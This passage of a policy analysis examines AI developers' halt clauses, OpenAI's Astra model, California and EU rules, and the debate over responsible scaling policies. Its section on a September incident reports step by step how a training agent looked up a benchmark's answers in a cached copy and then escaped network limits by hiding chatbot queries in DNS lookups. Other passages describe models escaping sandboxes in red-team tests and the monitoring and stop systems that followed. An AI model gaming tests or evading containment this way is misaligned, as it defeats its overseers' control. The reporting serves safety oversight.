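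The first reading has some support in the text, which refers to a model that "reaches" the threshold, not one that might have reached it. But it would let a company avoid every halt by delaying its declaration until the safeguards were ready. The second is a sensible safety policy that OpenAI perhaps should have written into the framework. The third is closest to the framework's wording, and under it OpenAI probably fell short for some or all of the 25 days, though it came closer to complying than a company that ignored the rule would have.

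#### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader accusation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta also calls the company's safety promises deceptive, and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

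California's lawsuit against OpenAI may never test the halt clause, because it stems from the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. The suit could still matter for the framework if a court decides that published safety promises can mislead the public. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

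#### The staff behind the decision

OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and supported such judgements. OpenAI says the team remains. Several senior safety staff had also left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

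### The September network escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's network restrictions. The agent was supposed to identify a person from biographical clues using only an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what happened next.

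When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines directly, without success. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, found a copy of the test in the offline cache and searched it for the answer. It then probed the network. OpenAI's web filter blocked a direct attempt to reach a public chatbot, but the agent discovered that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, was still connected to the internet. It hid questions to the chatbot inside address lookups.

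The agent's first attempts failed. After it lengthened its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, it received the correct answer to a test question about the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a wider connection.

Monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They shut it down about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had described in August for its most serious alerts. The agent did little damage compared with the Hugging Face attack, but the incident showed that both the network controls and the response could fail only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened them.

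The failure also undermined the company's written argument that the training was safe. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI said. It abandoned the model, even though the training had correctly penalised this behaviour. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

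Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day suspension, counted from the day of the escape. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so work on its other models probably stopped for less than 11 days.

This was much closer to a halt than anything the Critical tier had caused in August. It covered all of the most capable models and made no exception for work that already met the latest security requirements. But it was caused by a failed safeguard rather than a capability threshold, and OpenAI could make the repair required to resume. The company could not have known on 20 September how many other gaps it would find, but it had a much clearer idea of what to look for than a developer that needs a safeguard nobody has invented.

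### Astra's successors

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, in October but shelved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, although OpenAI had emphasised this quality in GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier. OpenAI withheld the model despite a commercial reason to release it, but this does not show that it stopped developing the model or its successors.

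OpenAI also rebuilt the systems in which it trains its models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company kept training and evaluation offline and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. In these tests, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The results show that much work remained after the August changes.

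Two months after limiting access to Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specifically for cybersecurity. Its *Safety* news page lists the model, dated 5 November, as a product that advances "aligned cybersecurity agents". The Critical designation had delayed and restricted cyber abilities but had not led OpenAI to stop developing them.

#### Safety cases and a faster stop

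OpenAI meanwhile made written safety arguments a larger part of its process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this standard "aspirational" because new abilities are hard to predict.

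By November, every research task in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The article describes Control Room, which OpenAI uses to stop research work centrally. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it asks Control Room for permission, which it doesn't get if someone has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are blocked until it recovers. This addresses September's problem of a run that nobody could stop automatically, although staff or the monitor still have to decide to stop a run.

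On 18 November OpenAI described its whole procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model moves from sandboxed research to employee use and then to public release, with a safety review before each step. At each stage the company considers whether its protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. Frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI wrote that these requirements slow its releases, and gave the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples.

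This procedure has an advantage over the old tier because it can stop work on a model that hasn't reached any named threshold. It would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whether or not they were Critical. But OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient at every step, and a safety case can rest on an assumption that turns out to be wrong, as happened in September.

Outsiders may be able to check more of this in future. In November OpenAI announced agreements giving four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Transluce and Goodfire will examine other parts of the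 training and testing. They will publish findings, but ITPro mentions no power for them to stop a run.

#### The missing framework

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical tier. It did not do so, and on 18 August 2026 it promised a revision. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law.

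OpenAI has released a Critical model and held back a later version of it under requirements for that level, including the halt clause, that have not changed since April 2025. There is no agreement on whether the company followed the halt clause in August. For the next Critical model, OpenAI could treat its Astra safeguards as the standard it was supposed to specify, which would allow development to continue from the first day.

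OpenAI has also begun to argue that such rules should apply to all developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They said the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and suggested that the first threshold should focus on how well humans can monitor a model, where Astra had done worse than its predecessor.

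## Pledges and laws that tell developers not to proceed

In August 2026 OpenAI decided for itself what its halt clause required. Since 2024 governments have tried to give outsiders some say in such decisions, first through a pledge and then through laws.

| Text | Duty | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Not to develop or deploy the model | The company cannot keep the risk below its own threshold | None |
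| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter, July 2025 | Not to go on developing, selling or using the model | The company does not judge the risk acceptable | European Commission; up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | To follow the company's own published framework | Whatever the framework specifies | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
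| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | To follow the company's own published framework | Whatever the framework specifies | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

### The Seoul pledge

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately mitigated them. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below a threshold.

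This pledge addresses missing safeguards more directly than most company frameworks do, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own risk and decides whether its mitigations work. The pledge has no inspectors or penalties. Four of the twelve signatories whose frameworks METR compared had set no conditions for halting development.

Anthropic signed too, but its 2026 policy allows it to continue in a close race even if its safeguards fall short, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge. Anthropic could reply that each company decides which risks are intolerable, and that the risk its model adds to an already dangerous field may be tolerable. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the policy breaks the pledge.

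### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that it soon will not, it must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. A company with no adequate safeguard therefore has to stop. The code also expects a company's framework to describe, at a high level, the safeguards that each tier will need, so the company is less able to leave a tier undefined.

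The company still judges its own risks against criteria that it wrote, but a regulator can now examine its assessment. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require mitigations, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Act gives it no express power to order a company to stop training. The Commission would find it hard to act against a developer that kept a dangerous model inside its American offices, except through the other products the developer sells in Europe.

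### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply mitigations, and review those mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

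The law sets no thresholds of its own and does not bar any model. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

New York came closer to an outright prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of what the company's framework contained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed to replace the prohibition with duties modelled on California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

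### How a voluntary halt becomes a legal duty

Without a law, a company that breaks a promise to halt faces only criticism. Under SB 53, the attorney general can take the company to court and show that its framework contained the promise, the model had met the company's trigger, and training continued without the safeguard. Because the company sets the trigger, legislators don't have to define a dangerous model or keep the definition up to date.

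This gives a developer more reason to follow its rule. It does little to stop a developer that misjudges its model, and almost nothing to stop one that rewrites the rule first. California allows a company to change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer on the timetable of OpenAI's Astra model could delete a halt clause on the day of its first warning, release the model 27 days later, and still have three days before it had to publish the change. Europe's code is stricter because signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an updated framework within five business days.

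The penalties are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if a court counted each day of a 25-day breach as a separate violation, the total would be $25 million, whereas 3 per cent of that company's turnover would be $1.5 billion. A lawsuit can also hurt a company by forcing it to hand over internal documents. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and employees are the most likely to know whether a company really stopped.

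### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over the duty to comply arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that the release broke the law. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the group alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place before release.

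OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the watchdog had misread it. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so on this reading no further safeguards were required. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one.

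Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not show that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

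That last argument is the strongest, because it holds even if OpenAI's reading was right. The company's reading added a second condition to the trigger, concerning an ability that it could not measure well. A developer that applied safeguards whenever it could not rule out a capability would probably have applied them here. OpenAI published its interpretation at the same time as the model, so nobody outside could object in time.

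California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator had ruled on the allegation when Nolan reported it on 10 February. California did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they did not, a company could benefit from its own unclear drafting. This would matter more for OpenAI's halt clause, which is also ambiguous.

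### The documents written for the law

OpenAI's halt clause is in its Preparedness Framework. Since May 2026, however, its official framework under California's law has been a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU code.

OpenAI does not commit to halting development in the new document, as it did in the old one, even though the highest tiers for cybersecurity and biological weapons have almost the same definitions as the old document's Critical tier. It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough mitigations, but it lists no safeguards for any particular tier. It also writes that it may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable. A strict reader could infer that it must otherwise stop,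 but a prosecutor would find that inference much harder to rely on than the words "halt further development".

When OpenAI warned about Astra in August, the document that California's law most directly required it to follow had no explicit halt clause. The older clause, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, still applied as company policy. In its announcement, OpenAI called that framework the foundation of its approach and wrote that it included practices beyond current legal requirements, which suggests that the company regards the halt as voluntary. The attorney general could respond that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", as OpenAI wrote, and that giving a false impression of either could count as a misleading statement. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, so the code's rule on proceeding applies to it whatever its own framework contains.

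Anthropic also published a separate document for the law, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. When SB 53 took effect in January, Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force, but it was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company continued to call voluntary. Seven weeks later Anthropic dropped the promise, leaving only narrow delay conditions that a legal text could repeat. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". His objection is to the existence of two texts, and it leaves open whether the compliance framework has its own halt rule.

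Companies have defensible reasons for keeping two documents. The law covers particular models and categories of risk that don't match a company's own, and OpenAI wants its internal policy to advance the science of managing severe risks. If companies could be fined for breaking every experimental promise, they would probably make fewer of them. The drawback is that the promises the public knows best are the hardest for regulators to enforce.

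### Why the same laws reward vague frameworks

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and not to violate it or lie about it. A company that can choose its own plan has a reason to choose one that is easy to comply with.

Suppose one developer promises to halt until its monitoring catches 99 per cent of simulated attacks, and another promises to halt until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Both go ahead when their monitoring catches 95 per cent. The first has broken the law and the second has a good defence, although their models are equally dangerous. The first could have avoided this by making a less specific promise, which would have counted equally as a framework under the law.

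OpenAI's new document fits this prediction, since it is less specific about Critical-level models than the policy it accompanies. That is one example, and a summary for regulators might be brief for other reasons. Precision also has some advantages for a company, because it is easier to prove compliance with a clear rule than with an ambiguous one. A regulator that can ask for more detail, as the Commission can, further weakens the incentive to be vague. To remove that incentive, a legislature would have to set minimum requirements itself or give an agency the power to do so.

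### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before moving past capability thresholds. The proposals differ mainly in who would enforce the rule.

#### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, proposes shared standards that would require safeguards at each threshold and limit how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. OpenAI wants this limit because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it.

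Such a limit could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman's view that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term, and that society will later have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

OpenAI did not name a body to set the limits, judge the safeguards or punish a breach. It accepted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". It argued for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, which is also why companies include competitor clauses in their own frameworks. If nobody enforces the standards, careful companies can still fall behind.

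#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training or internal use, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company.
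4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. An agency would control the pace of development through capability thresholds and required safeguards.

The second element would extend a power that Anthropic proposed in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that a "well-defined administrative process" should govern these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

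The fifth element is the closest to a tier that halts development. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes an earlier version as a system of checkpoints, where a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties to advance. In the November version, an agency would set the thresholds and safeguards, and could block the training or deployment of a model that lacked the safeguards. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a detailed summary, the agency could do so even if the model posed no imminent danger. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the element similarly.

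Under such a law, the company would no longer decide where the threshold lies, what counts as adequate, or when the rule changes. The law would not solve the technical problem. An agency could also leave a tier undefined or set a standard that nobody can meet, and a company would then have to wait for the agency to act instead of amending its own policy.

The waiting period, by contrast, ends on a set date, whether or not a safeguard is ready. Amodei suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. If each generation of models relies on help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen a ten-month development cycle by about 30 per cent but make a one-month cycle four times as long. A company could complete no more than about four generations a year, however fast AI made the research. Anthropic's own experimental version lasts 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations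 a year.

#### Objections to the plan

thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they have teeth. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access has partly failed already, since even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

Hot Air argues that the outside auditors are too close to Anthropic and its backers to be independent. The article relies heavily on personal insinuation, but experts with no ties to the industry are scarce, which is a problem for any such law. The article also repeats an allegation that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the computing used for today's best models. If so, more companies would have to do the paperwork, but a rule based on capabilities would still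 stop only models that reached its thresholds.

Chinese developers would not have to obey an American law, so Amodei proposed combining regulation with controls on chip exports, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and stronger protection for model weights. Those measures might preserve an American lead for a while, but they would not make a foreign developer adopt the missing safeguard.

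#### Anthropic's delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic will postpone pretraining further if the improvements are not good enough by January.

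No published rule required this delay, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that a developer will accept one without a binding commitment. But Anthropic chose the length and will judge whether the improvements are sufficient, and outsiders have little way to check whether it would have been ready to start in November. Hot Air quotes a critic who suspects that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule.

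#### The prospects for a federal law

Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they followed the regulations.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

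## Whether an unmet requirement can stand in for an explicit ban

The proposals of November 2026 would put conditional tiers into law. In October 2023, when only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, supporters of the policy were already arguing that such tiers were a better way to get a pause than demanding one. Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, made the claim in the title of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). "RSP", short for responsible scaling policy, was then the usual name for a safety framework. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in *We're Not Ready* (2023), more than a year before he joined Anthropic. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

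Neither of them thought company promises would be enough. In Hubinger's plan, companies would promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would then turn those promises into law. Nobody knew what test could prove that a model able to seize control from people was safe, so he wanted every policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" for models that capable. Researchers would fill it once they could examine why a model behaves as it does. A company that reached that level before then would have to stop building larger models and move its resources to solving that problem.

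### The case for a conditional pause

Karnofsky would have preferred a much stricter approach. If everyone had shared his views, regulators around the world would have paused all work on more capable general AI until it was clear how to continue with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought such pauses might add up to decades. But some people found the danger far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. He thought all of them could accept a pause under certain conditions, and that people who had agreed to prepare for one could revise the conditions later.

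Some readers thought he was compromising too early. One replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market falls that would follow if the pause also covered chips.

Hubinger argued that companies would sign because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future revenue more readily than revenue they already have. This probably helps explain why frameworks spread so quickly, but it is also a weakness, because the company has to give up real revenue once the model arrives. Anthropic made its promise to pause when none of its models was near the higher levels, and withdrew it as its models came closer.

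Supporters also liked that the restrictions would begin only when there was evidence of danger. Hubinger thought that careful engineers could reliably test what a model is able to do, but Anthropic found that its biology tests were less decisive than that. Karnofsky pointed out in 2023 that better techniques can make a finished model more dangerous, and that thieves might already have copied it by then. For this reason, he thought that training models even slightly larger than those of 2023 added to the risk. A tier that takes effect only after a dangerous test result does not address this risk.

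Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies created urgency around key protections and made a pause more likely if a developer could not put them in place quickly enough. Anthropic's work on ASL-3 is good evidence for the first claim. The evidence on the second is mixed, because OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra, but Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before anything triggered it.

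Hubinger's last argument addressed people who wanted an immediate pause. He wrote that if they had a condition in mind for ending it, they should campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. For those who wanted a permanent stop, he suggested thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet", because he thought neither companies nor governments would yet accept an explicit ban.

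On that view, an unmet requirement can stand in for a ban, but only if the people who accept it understand what they are accepting. A company that accepts a condition it expects to meet has not agreed to a ban. If it finds it can't meet the condition, it will probably conclude that the condition was a mistake. Karnofsky came to see the requirements for Anthropic's highest tiers this way.

### Who sets the test and the exit

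Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, published the most detailed early criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, then shows that its activity stays within that limit. If it can't show this because it doesn't understand its own system, it has failed. Anthropic's policy instead listed warning signs and used words such as "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. If something went wrong, outsiders could not tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or had bad luck.

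Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Some answers were above 1 per cent, and the highest was 5 per cent. These were informal guesses from people he chose, but the lack of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence against them. Anthropic has run models under ASL-3 for about 18 months, and even with a 5 per cent yearly risk, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would be about 93 per cent.

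He objected especially to "white knight" clauses, his term for clauses that let a careful company race ahead to stop a careless one. He wrote that every company thinks it is the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to solve safety, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He gave Anthropic credit for adopting only a weak version in 2023. Anthropic broadened the clause in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 with a policy that usually lets the company continue without that justification.

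Supporters often said that the early policies were first drafts that would become stricter. Campos asked for an example of any industry where that had happened within five years. The only comparable case he could think of was aviation, where it had taken decades and many crashes. Three years later, Anthropic has removed its pause and never specified its ASL-4 safeguards. OpenAI now requires more before it trains a model than it did in 2023, but it added many of those requirements after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is closer to how aviation became stricter after crashes.

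A supporter replied under Campos's post that everyone agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the real question was whether they would make stronger regulation easier to pass. This person expected many more chances to legislate as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there would be too little time to correct a weak first law. Legislators in California and New York built on the voluntary frameworks, as the supporter hoped, but let companies keep choosing most of what the frameworks contain.

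#### The blank tier as a public assurance

Akash Wasil, another early critic, worried that the policies would give policymakers a misleadingly positive impression. He summarised the message from AI companies as "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". Hubinger accused him of not having read Anthropic's policy. The policy did set detailed conditions for ASL-3, but Wasil was right that its conditions for ASL-4, where a pause was most likely to be long, were unclear.

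A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a LessWrong dialogue, called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions". In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post noted that Anthropic had still not added the ASL-4 requirements. The reviewer thought voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", but that policies enforced through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government regulation had been the second step of his plan.

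After the release of Claude Opus 4, Hubinger rejected a claim that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, writing that the thresholds were "clearly specified". That was true of the capabilities, but the safeguards were still missing. Readers who knew only that Anthropic had defined ASL-4 could easily have believed that it also knew what it would do on reaching that level.

#### One company stopping alone

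Supporters and critics mostly agreed that a single company could not solve the problem. METR, which set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky feared a pause covering only some countries or companies would leave AI development to people who worried less about the risks. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Campos thought a company that restricted itself too much would fall behind.

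Karnofsky and Campos disagreed about what companies should promise. Karnofsky recommended escape clauses. Campos wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments", admit that they could not show the measures were sufficient, and separately publish which measures would be. Companies could also promise to adopt those stronger measures if every other large developer did so under reliable enforcement.

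Anthropic's 2026 policy follows some of this advice by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. But the company kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", and it promises to match its competitors' protections only in a few narrow situations.

### Four designs for a tier with no known safeguard

The arguments above are easier to compare with a single example. A company's model reaches a dangerous tier two years before an adequate safeguard exists. Counting in months from that date, and with all figures assumed for illustration:

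- By month 2, the company can write a safeguard standard.
- By month 4, a rival with no comparable rule has an equally dangerous model.
- By month 9, the company can install the best protection that engineers already know how to build, which lowers the risk but not enough.
- By month 24, an adequate safeguard is ready.

The table shows what happens if the company follows its rule and ignores the rival.

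| What the tier contains | When the halt ends | Months of work without adequate protection, up to month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the company need only write a standard | Month 2 | 22 |
| Nothing, and the company must write a standard and meet it | Month 9, if it writes one that known measures satisfy | 15 |
| A result that the safeguard must achieve | Month 24, if nobody approves an inadequate safeguard | 0 |
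| A list of measures | Month 9, if the list contains only known measures | 15 |
| A line that only an outside body can lift | Month 24, plus the time the body takes to decide | 0 |

#### Leaving the tier blank

A company writing its own standard knows that one version will let it resume at month 9 and another at month 24, a difference of 15 months of revenue and research. A careful company might still choose the stricter version, but the rule doesn't require it to. In Hubinger's plan, governments would have made the final standard mandatory. If the developer writes the standard instead, the design loses the feature that was supposed to make it safe.

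#### Specifying a result

Karnofsky's 2024 example about weapons advice is a tier of this kind. Under it, a developer without adequate protection may not even store the model. Read literally, that rule would require the company here to delete its model at month 0 and train it again two years later. That would protect the weights, but researchers would lose the model they most need to test the safeguard on.

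The design also depends on how the company judges success. If it reviews its protection every three months from month 9 to month 21, and each review has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 41 per cent. A 2 per cent error rate would reduce this to about 10 per cent. The company should therefore have to explain what changed before each new attempt, and someone with no stake in the result should run the review.

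Campos's approach would set a numerical limit, such as a maximum chance of killing a given share of humanity. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. Engineers can make such estimates because they understand how reactors fail. Nobody understands AI models that well, so a company might be unable to prove at month 24 that its safeguard meets the limit, even if the safeguard is adequate. A numerical requirement is therefore the closest of the conditional designs to a ban, provided that the developer has to prove that it meets the limit and cannot relax it.

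#### Specifying measures

A list of measures is the easiest design to audit, since an inspector can check whether a company has installed each one. But the list has to be right, and when a tier has no known safeguard, its drafters have little basis for choosing the measures. In the example, the company installs everything by month 9 and complies with the requirement while the danger remains.

If the list includes something nobody can build yet, such as RAND's tamperproof devices, the halt could last longer than two years. Even if engineers found a different adequate safeguard at month 24, the halt would continue unless the company amended the list. This design works better against theft, where the methods of attack are well known, than against misaligned models.

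#### A line that an outside body controls

A rule against building the model would take effect before month 0, so there would be no weights to steal. In 2023 Karnofsky considered a similar rule, a US law barring training runs larger than those of the time until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. He thought it would probably be good even with weak enforcement and no foreign participation, because it would show the world that the danger was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. The main difference between the law and the order was how long each would last.

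Such a line also weakens the company's incentive to pay for the safeguard. If lost funding delayed the safeguard from month 24 to month 36, the halt would last a year longer. The outside body could restore the incentive by publishing the evidence it would accept, and the line would then become a required result, judged independently. The body might also give way to pressure, as Wisconsin's legislature did over its mining moratorium.

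Creating the body also takes time. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that regulation must be in place beforehand, because one breakthrough might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training.

#### What the rival changes

At month 4, the rival's model exists, and the company's rule does not apply to it. Whatever design the company chose, its halt delays the arrival of a dangerous, unprotected model by at most four months. If the company's policy has a competitor clause, the halt may also end or weaken then.

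Stopping still has some value after month 4, because it leaves one fewer copy to steal and one fewer company whose customers could misuse the model. But a two-year halt can prevent most of the danger for those two years only if some authority can also stop the rival. An unmet requirement in one company's policy can therefore stand in for a ban on that company if the required result is strict and someone outside the company judges whether the company has achieved it, but it can't replace a ban on the technology.

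### What the participants have said since the rewrite

The 2024 primer supports Karnofsky's claim that he always meant conditional commitments to lead to regulation, although its general formula is a promise to delay and does not mention rivals. He has, however, changed his mind about conditional pauses that lack government support. In 2023 he wrote that without political support for strict regulation, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". By 2026 that support was missing, and he led the work that removed the pause from Anthropic's policy.

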